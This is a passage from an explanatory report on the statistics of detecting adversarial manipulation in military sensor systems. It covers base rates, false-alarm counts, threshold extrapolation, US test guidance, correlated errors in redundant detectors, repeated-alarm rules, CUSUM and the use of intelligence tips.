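Precision varies by a factor of about 400 down the second column, while the number of false alarms, in the last column, barely changes. A commander who does not know how common attacks are can therefore still plan staffing from the number of false alarms. The base rate matters when deciding how much effort to give each alarm.

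### Thresholds beyond the data

A developer who wants a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 but has only 10,000 independent clean images can't find the right threshold by counting, because those images would produce an average of only 0.1 false positives at that threshold. The developer can extrapolate using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods worse than any on record.

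The developer first picks a fairly high score u that a small but countable number of clean inputs exceed. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high enough u follow approximately one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. If k of the n clean scores are above u, the false-positive rate at a higher threshold t is about

F(t) = (k / n) × [1 + ξ × (t − u) / σ]^(−1/ξ)

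The developer estimates the scale σ and the shape ξ from the k scores above u. If ξ is positive, very high scores are relatively common, and if it is negative, scores have an upper limit. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential, (k / n) × e^(−(t − u)/σ).

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 clean scores are above u and the best estimate of ξ is zero. The false-alarm rate at u is 2%, and it has to fall by a factor of 2,000 to reach 1 in 100,000. Since ln 2,000 is 7.6, the threshold should be at u + 7.6σ.

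The method's weakness is its estimate of ξ, which has a standard error of about 0.07 with 200 scores, so a true value of 0.1 or −0.1 would not be surprising. If ξ is 0.1, and σ is right, the chosen threshold gives a false-positive rate of 7 in 100,000, seven times the target. If ξ is −0.1, the rate is about 1 in 80 million, and the developer has set the threshold needlessly high and will miss attacks as a result. The method is better than guessing, but its result should have an error range of roughly a factor of ten, and more if the extrapolation goes further.

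Neighbouring frames produce runs of high scores, so the developer should keep only the highest score from each clip, which turns F into a rate per clip. Repeating the fit with several values of u shows whether the estimate depends on that choice. Many detectors squeeze their scores into the range from 0 to 1, which crowds the highest ones together, so fitting the original scores is usually better.

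Fitting a curve to the upper tail of the scores does not protect against a change in conditions. The curve describes the distribution that supplied the data, and rare objects missing from that data can dominate the tail in operation. Suppose the 10,000 clean images came from a training range with no caged tanks, but one in 1,000 clean images in the field shows a caged tank. If the detector flags half of those images, they add 5 in 10,000 to the false-positive rate, which is 50 times the developer's target. The developer could not have detected this problem from the original scores, even if the curve fitted them well.

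This seems a likely way for such forecasts to fail. The Department of Defense's guidebook notes that the errors of models that predict a quantity often lack smooth tails, and that extreme outliers far from the centre of the data are not unusual. A detector's scores could well behave the same way. Extrapolation is therefore a reasonable way to choose a provisional threshold, but it is a poor substitute for clean images from the field when a buyer needs to know whether a detector meets its requirement.

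### What alarm counts reveal

Once a detector is in service, the easiest thing to record is how often it goes off. The share of all inputs that raise an alarm, A, combines true and false alarms:

A = b × D + (1 − b) × F = F + b × (D − F)

When attacks are rare, b is tiny and A is almost equal to F. The drone detector in the earlier example had a false-positive rate of 1%, and its alarm rate was 1.016% when one image in 6,000 was manipulated.

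A unit can measure the false-positive rate in its own area, with its own cameras and weather, by counting alarms over a period when attacks are known to be rare. It doesn't need to know which inputs are clean, although any attacks that occur will make the estimate slightly too high. The detector can run silently during this trial so that the crew doesn't learn to ignore it. Erbacher, whose staffing estimate used false alarms as a share of all traffic, argues that researchers should build data sets specifically for projecting false alarms.

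The same fact makes the counts nearly useless for measuring how often attacks occur. Rearranging the formula gives

b = (A − F) / (D − F)

Epidemiologists use this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works when the disease is common or F is known very precisely. For the drone, A − F is only 0.016 percentage points, so a small error in F can exceed the difference. If the laboratory measured F as 0.95% when it was 1%, the formula would put the base rate at about 1 in 1,400, more than four times too high. If the laboratory measured 1.02%, the estimated base rate would be negative. Even reducing the margin of error in F to 0.016 points, the same size as the difference, would take about 1.5 million independent clean images.

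Chance variation in the field adds to the difficulty. In the ten-hour flight, the detector raised about 3,600 false alarms and 57 true ones. Even if every false alarm were independent, their number would typically vary by about 60 from one such flight to the next. A flight with no attacks but slightly more false alarms than usual would therefore produce the same total as a flight with all 57 true alarms. A change of scenery can affect the total far more than chance does. In the weighting example, moving from desert to town raised the false-positive rate fiftyfold. A sudden rise in alarms may therefore mean either that an opponent has started using patches or that the drone is flying over different terrain.

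The count does limit how high the base rate could be. If every alarm were true, the base rate would be A / D, or 1.07% for the drone, so a unit could rule out that one image in 20 was manipulated. A more precise estimate requires finding out which alarms were true. Suppose analysts investigate a random tenth of the 3,656 alarms and confirm six of 366. Precision is then estimated at 1.6%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 3.5%. Multiplying by A / D gives a base rate between about 1 in 15,500 and 1 in 2,600. The interval is wide, but it covers the true value of 1 in 6,000 and doesn't depend on a laboratory estimate of F.

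The calculation still assumes that D is right. A new kind of patch that the detector never flags would not appear in either the count or the sample. The six confirmed alarms could also all come from one vehicle, which would make them weak evidence about the next flight. Analysts also need a reliable way to check whether an alarm was a real attack, such as a second sensor or a later visit to the site, because people often can't tell from the image alone.

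Companies routinely check whether alerts are false. Erbacher cites a survey of security executives at large firms in which 37% received more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour, and 52% of the alerts were false. The total alone would be little help in estimating the number of real attacks.

### What US test guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the binding US rules for operational tests of these systems. It covers systems that use machine learning, with an emphasis on models trained from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI for now. Several of its requirements match the steps above. Testers must keep a test set that shares no items with the developer's data and that the developer never sees. This set must represent operational conditions and include examples unlike the training data. Tests of survivability must include attempts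 to deceive the AI. After fielding, testers must enable timely detection of drift, meaning changes in the incoming data.

The manual also requires each programme's test strategy to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. It sets no maximum for false alarms and no minimum number of clean inputs, and it doesn't require testers to recalculate precision for a realistic base rate. A programme could stage attacks in half of its trials, report 95% precision and meet the requirement to report precision, even if nearly all of the detector's alarms in service would be false. An evaluator might object that such a test set doesn't represent operations, since the manual calls for representative data. But the manual also calls for attacks, and it doesn't explain how to reconcile the two.

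The guidebook, which advises testers at the earlier, developmental stage, comes closer to addressing the base-rate problem. It gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate and useless. It advises testers to find out how much a system's users value precision against recall, because a combined score such as F1 hides unacceptable levels of either. Its discussion of these measures does not mention that precision will fall if attacks are rarer in operation than in the test.

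The guidebook recommends checking for drift by comparing recent operational inputs with the test data. It notes that this may require recording inputs and outputs that no single mission needs. A unit would need the same recordings to measure its own alarm rate by terrain and weather, so a programme that funds them can use them for both purposes.

Standards for other alarms are more specific. Leber and Pibida report that American national standards for radiation detectors commonly allow at most one false alarm in 1,000 encounters or, for instruments that monitor continuously, one in two hours. Those limits would be too loose for the drone camera, which would raise 36 false alarms an hour at a rate of one in 1,000. But a buyer can test a product against such limits, and a supplier knows in advance what will count as failure.

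A task force under what is now the US Department of War released standard criteria for testing counter-drone systems in March 2026 and later published the full unclassified version, according to the department's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria* (2026). One aim is to combine data from different events. This would be especially useful for estimating false alarms, because a dozen exercises in different places supply more independent clean hours than one long exercise at a single range. GAO reports that, as of March 2026, defence officials planned to revise their weapon-testing policies by the end of the year, mainly to make testing more iterative.

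A programme can set a limit on false alarms without waiting for new rules, because the manual already tells test planners to add measures suited to the mission. One such measure could be "no more than three false alarms in eight hours, with 95% confidence, in each listed type of terrain".

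## Calculations of what second checks, repeated alarms and advance warning add

A unit whose detector raises mostly false alarms can make its alarms more reliable by adding other evidence. It can check flagged inputs with a second system, wait for an alarm to repeat, or find out in advance where attacks are likely. A second check or a repeat multiplies the odds of an attack by another likelihood ratio, while advance warning raises the odds before the detector runs. The calculated gains are enormous, mostly because the calculations treat each new piece of evidence as independent of the last.

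### A second machine for flagged cargo

Cazares extends the cargo example with a more expensive machine that examines only the 590 items the screener flagged. It flags 88 of the 90 threats among them and 20 of the 500 harmless items.

| Items | Threats | Harmless | Share that are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cargo | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Flagged by the screener | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Flagged by both machines | 88 | 20 | 81% |

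Precision rises from 15% to 81%, while detection falls only from 90% to 88%. Most of the gain comes from the screener, which raises the share of threats in the cargo that the expensive machine examines from 1% to 15%. The expensive machine's better error rates explain little of it. Used alone on all the cargo at the same rates, that machine would raise about 98 true alarms and 400 false ones, a precision of 20%.

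Twelve threats still reach the aircraft. The screener passed ten of them, so the expensive machine never checked them. An operator who worried more about misses could run both machines on everything and act if either raised an alarm. If the two machines' errors were independent, this would catch 99.8% of threats, but it would also flag 8.8% of harmless items, and precision would drop to 10%.

### When the same objects fool both machines

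In odds, the two-stage calculation is 1:100 × 18 × 24.4, which gives 440:100, or 88:20. The 24.4 is the expensive machine's likelihood ratio on items the screener has already flagged. A buyer is more likely to have results from testing each machine separately on ordinary cargo. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from those tests is correct only if the machines err independently, so that a harmless item wrongly flagged by one is no more likely than any other harmless item to be wrongly flagged by the second.

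Suppose the expensive machine flags 4% of ordinary harmless cargo, but 200 of the screener's 500 false alarms are dense blocks of cheese that it also flags. With 4% of the other 300, that makes 212 false alarms, and precision falls from 81% to 29%. At worst, all 400 harmless items that the expensive machine would flag are among the screener's 500 false alarms, and precision is 18%.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a useful approximation. If two networks each err with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

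probability that both err ≈ ρ × p + p²

When errors are rare, p² is tiny, so even a small correlation makes the correlation term larger than p². The table shows the effect of adding a second attack detector with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate to the drone camera. It assumes that the misses are independent, so both detectors flag 54 of the 60 manipulated images.

| Correlation between false alarms | Clean images flagged by both | False alarms in ten hours | Precision |
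|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 36 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 72 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 0.26% | about 930 | 5.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | about 2,170 | 2.4% |
| No second detector | 1% (one detector) | about 3,600 | 1.6% |

The correlations in the lower rows are realistic for neural networks. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave pairs of networks the same small images to classify, their errors had correlations of 0.57 to 0.74. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation, but changing the architecture hardly did. Networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different angles had an average correlation of about 0.25. These were labelling errors on toy images, so they are only a rough guide to the false alarms of attack detectors. Still, they suggest that using a different view reduces shared errors more than using a different network.

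Training networks to make different errors helped only a little. In one experiment it brought the correlation below 0.3, but at the most extreme setting the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly, so a tester might as well run both detectors on the same clean images and count how often both raise an alarm.

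Adding more detectors of the same kind brings diminishing returns. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about pictures and found that they were statistically equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the majority outvoted the best model's correct answer.

Checks that use different kinds of evidence overlap less. *Failing to Learn* (2017) compared two checks for finding an object detector's mistakes in video-game footage, one across time and the other across stereo images. With one detector, the time check flagged 13,205 suspected errors and the stereo check flagged 8,572, but only 2,637 appeared in both sets. Using both checks could therefore find more errors, but requiring them to agree would discard 86% of everything they flagged, including any genuine errors that only one of them found.

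A second check can also fail to return an answer. In the ensemble for detecting generated images that Singh and colleagues tested, three of the five scores depended on the same image-preparation step. On a one-pixel image, four scores were missing, and the remaining score gave about a 2% chance that the image was generated. The ensemble still reported 99.85%, because its training had not included missing scores. Requiring scores from at least two different architectures would have made it return no verdict. A damaged camera frame could cause a similar failure, so a two-stage alarm needs an explicit rule for when a check returns nothing.

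### Waiting for the alarm to repeat

Video allows a quicker second check, since another image arrives a tenth of a second later. If the drone's detector wrongly flags 1% of clean images and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags three successive clean images is 0.01³, or one in a million.

This assumption fails for a painted mural or a patterned tarpaulin. If a false alarm on one image repeats on the next 90% of the time, the probability of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%. The rule then removes only 19% of the false alarms.

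Such persistence is normal because successive images look much alike. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, expect most false detections around a vehicle to come from stationary features seen from a particular angle.

The effect is clearer if the crew counts vehicles. The drone saw 6,000 vehicles for 60 images each, and one carried a patch.

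| How false alarms repeat | Clean vehicles flagged after one alarm | After three in a row | Precision with the three-image rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from image to image | about 2,700 | 0.3 on average | 74% |
| Next image also flagged 90% of the time | about 400 | about 320 | 0.3% |
| Every image of the same vehicle flagged | 60 | 60 | 1.6% |

Independent errors cause the most needless responses if a crew reacts to every alarm, but the fewest if it waits for three. A developer therefore has to measure how long false alarms last before choosing between these rules.

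Misses persist too, so a detector's repeated silence is weaker evidence than it seems. In an example from Motro and Ghosh, a tracking program calculates a 99.9% probability that a car is present, and then the detector misses it three times in a row. If misses are independent and occur 5% of the time, the probability that the car is still there drops to 11%. If misses tend to persist, it drops only to 87.5%. Motro and Ghosh built this persistence into a tracker, which improved its performance with three vehicle detectors. Likewise, an attack detector's silence over 60 images of one tank is much weaker evidence than 60 independent negative results.

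A rule that requires an unbroken run of alarms also misses some real attacks. If errors are independent and the detection rate is 95%, the chance of flagging three given manipulated images in a row is 86%. Requiring three alarms in any five images raises this to 99.9%, with a false-alarm probability of about one in 100,000. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) uses a similar rule to identify persistent errors in an object detector, requiring 10 of 15 frames. It bases the 15-frame window on a critical reaction time of about half a second at 30 frames a second, which is a sensible method. For the drone, which takes ten images a second, half a second gives a window of five images.

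The measured benefits of requiring repeated detections vary widely. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, tested a fire and smoke detector on 49 video clips at Romania's Military Technical Academy. When any single frame could raise an alarm, the detector flagged all 24 clips with fire or smoke and 13 of the 25 without. When an alarm had to persist over several frames and pass filters for size, colour and confidence, the detector flagged 23 of the clips with fire or smoke and one of those without.

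That is a large improvement, though the filters account for some of it, and one false alarm in 25 clips is compatible with a true rate as high as 20%. In the same study, voting across frames corrected number plates that the software had misread occasionally, but not those it had misread in almost every frame.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) reports a much smaller gain from extra frames. Its monitor examines the internal activity of a laser-based object detector and warns when the detector has probably missed something. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the frames with misses, the monitor wrongly flagged 82.6% of the other frames when it used one frame and 77.4% when it used eight. The monitor looks for ordinary errors, not attacks, but the result illustrates that extra frames cannot do much for a detector whose scores barely separate the cases it is meant to distinguish.

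### Adding up evidence over time

A rule that counts alarms ignores how strong each one was. Sequential tests instead add up evidence until there is enough to act. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which keeps a running score S. For each new measurement x, it calculates

S = max(0, previous S + ln[g(x) / f(x)])

Here f(x) is the probability of x in normal operation and g(x) its probability during an attack. The fraction is a likelihood ratio, and adding the logarithms of these ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. CUSUM raises an alarm when S reaches a limit b. Resetting negative totals to zero stops a long quiet period from hiding the start of an attack.

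For simplicity, let x be the drone detector's yes-or-no output. An alarm adds ln(0.95 / 0.01), or 4.6, and a silent image subtracts 3.0. With b at 13, three alarms in a row are enough to reach the threshold, as are four alarms with one silent image among them. If errors are independent, the average time between false alarms is at least e^13 images, which is about 440,000 images or 12 hours of flying. Raising b by 2.3 makes that interval ten times longer but delays a true alarm by only about half an image on average.

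Like the three-image rule, this favourable trade-off depends on false alarms being independent from one image to the next. A mural that sets off the detector in every image will push S past 13 after three images, just as a patch would.

Guo and Su (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied CUSUM to software that predicts where nearby road users will go. The prediction errors fell into a low group and a high group, and could stay in either for some time. They gave each group its own threshold. They tested the method by altering recorded vehicle paths from a known moment onward, in ways that were physically plausible but made the predictions worse.

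In simulations where each group tended to persist, ordinary CUSUM had a worst-case average delay of 18.7 steps and gave a false alarm about every 1,200 steps. Separate thresholds cut the delay to 11.2 steps and lengthened the interval between false alarms to about 2,200. When the errors stayed in one group throughout, the delay fell only from 12.3 steps to 11.8. In another comparison, the delay was 8.2 steps with advance information about how an attack would change the errors and 12.4 without it. A unit facing a new kind of attack is closer to the second case.

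These are real gains, but one false alarm every 2,200 steps is still frequent for a camera. At ten images a second, that is one in under four minutes, or about 130 in an eight-hour shift. The drone crew in the earlier example could handle three. Guo and Su could raise the thresholds to reduce false alarms, but detection would take longer.

Another approach is to judge a whole clip at once. *USAD* (2026) compares 40 frames of a suspect video with 40 clean ones and tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance. It detected 81.5% of successfully attacked videos with no false alarms. Pooling frames suits attacks that make small changes to many frames, since the changes add up. However, the test had clean frames of the same kind of scene for comparison, which a drone crew over unfamiliar ground may not have.

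### What advance warning adds

Intelligence can raise the estimated odds of an attack before the camera is switched on. Suppose a prisoner reveals that vehicles on a certain road carry patches, and analysts raise their estimate of the base rate there from 1 in 6,000 images to 1 in 100. The prior odds become 1:99, and an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 95 raises them to 95:99. The detector's precision therefore rises from 1.6% to 49%.

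With advance warning, the detector still wrongly flags about 3,600 clean images over ten hours, but it now also flags about 3,400 manipulated ones. Each alarm is therefore more likely to be real, and the crew has nearly twice as many to check.

A tip is also an alarm for a rare event, so it has its own likelihood ratio. To raise the odds of a patch from 1:5,999 to 1:99, a tip must be about 61 times as likely when patches are that common as when they are not. Few sources have a long enough record to establish this. Precision averages 33% if such tips are right half the time and the ordinary base rate applies otherwise, and 10% if they are right one time in ten.

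A unit can also change the detector's threshold by place and time. Under the cost rule, the threshold should be stricter when the base rate is low and looser when it is high. The strict and loose settings below are invented, but all three settings could belong to one detector whose scores follow bell curves.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alarms per hour | Precision at 1 in 6,000 | Precision at 1 in 100 |
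|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.01% | about 4 | 50% | 98% |
| Standard | 95% | 1% | about 360 | 1.6% | 49% |
| Loose | 99% | 5% | about 1,800 | 0.3% | 17% |

A crew might use the standard setting on the road named in the tip and the strict one everywhere else. If the tip names the wrong road, the detector will be on the strict setting where the vehicles with patches are. It will miss 40% of the manipulated images instead of 5%, and the crew will have less reason to suspect that anything is wrong. An opponent who learns of the policy could plant a false tip. Limiting how strict the threshold can become on roads without a warning would reduce the risk, but it would also produce more false alarms there.

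Analysts can also count the same evidence twice. If they raise the base rate for a road because the same detector went off there often last week, a mural beside the road could have caused both the higher base rate and this week's alarms. The base rate should come from other sources, such as prisoners, captured equipment or confirmed attacks.

The visible features of a scene may be a poor guide to when a detector needs a different threshold. Guo and Su found that the number of road users, their speeds and the look of the map hardly differed between the groups with low and high prediction errors. They inferred the group from the errors instead. An opponent might be able to exploit a threshold that adapts to recent data in this way, for instance by introducing a change gradually.

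### Matching the response to the precision

A crew can respond to an alarm in ways that fall between ignoring it and stopping the mission. Each response has its own cost, and the cost rule gives the minimum precision at which that response is worthwhile. The costs here are again invented.

| Response | Cost, as a share of the loss it can prevent | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|
| Save the image and its score | 1/10,000 | 0.01% |
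| Check with another sensor | 1/100 | 1% |
| Slow down or circle for a new view | 1/10 | 9% |
| Stop automatic recognition and hand over to a person | 1 | 50% |

On an ordinary road, one alarm from the drone's detector has a precision of 1.6%. That is enough to justify saving the image and checking with another sensor, such as a thermal camera. If that check confirms 90% of true alarms and 9% of false ones, its likelihood ratio is 10, and a confirmed alarm has a precision of 14%. The drone can then circle to get another view. If that view is equally informative and also confirms the alarm, precision reaches 61%, and a handover is worthwhile. On the road named in the tip, the first alarm would justify circling at once.

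Requiring each check to confirm the alarm means that more attacks are missed. If the detector catches 95% of manipulated images and each of the two checks confirms 90% of those it receives, only 77% reach the person. The precision figures assume that the detector and the checks make errors independently, which is a reason to prefer the thermal camera and the new angle to running more software on the original picture.

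Dumitru and Spînu's surveillance system uses a simple version of this arrangement. It logs every detection but raises an alarm only for events that need an operator's attention. After an alarm, it suppresses further alarms with the same camera, event type and subject for a set time, so two unauthorised vehicles still produce two alarms. The study did not measure whether this improved operators' responses.

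Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor raises too many false alarms to be used alone, so they recommend combining its output with other evidence in a system that can fall back to a safer mode. In Cazares's example of a vehicle searching for buried bombs, staff examine each flagged spot with a remotely operated robot, so a false alarm delays the convoy but doesn't send anyone near a suspected bomb.

One drawback of a handover is that the person needs time to understand the situation. The students who checked images took about three seconds for each, half the time that a vehicle stays in the drone's view, and they had no aircraft to control. If the drone circles before the handover, the person gets more time and a second viewing angle.
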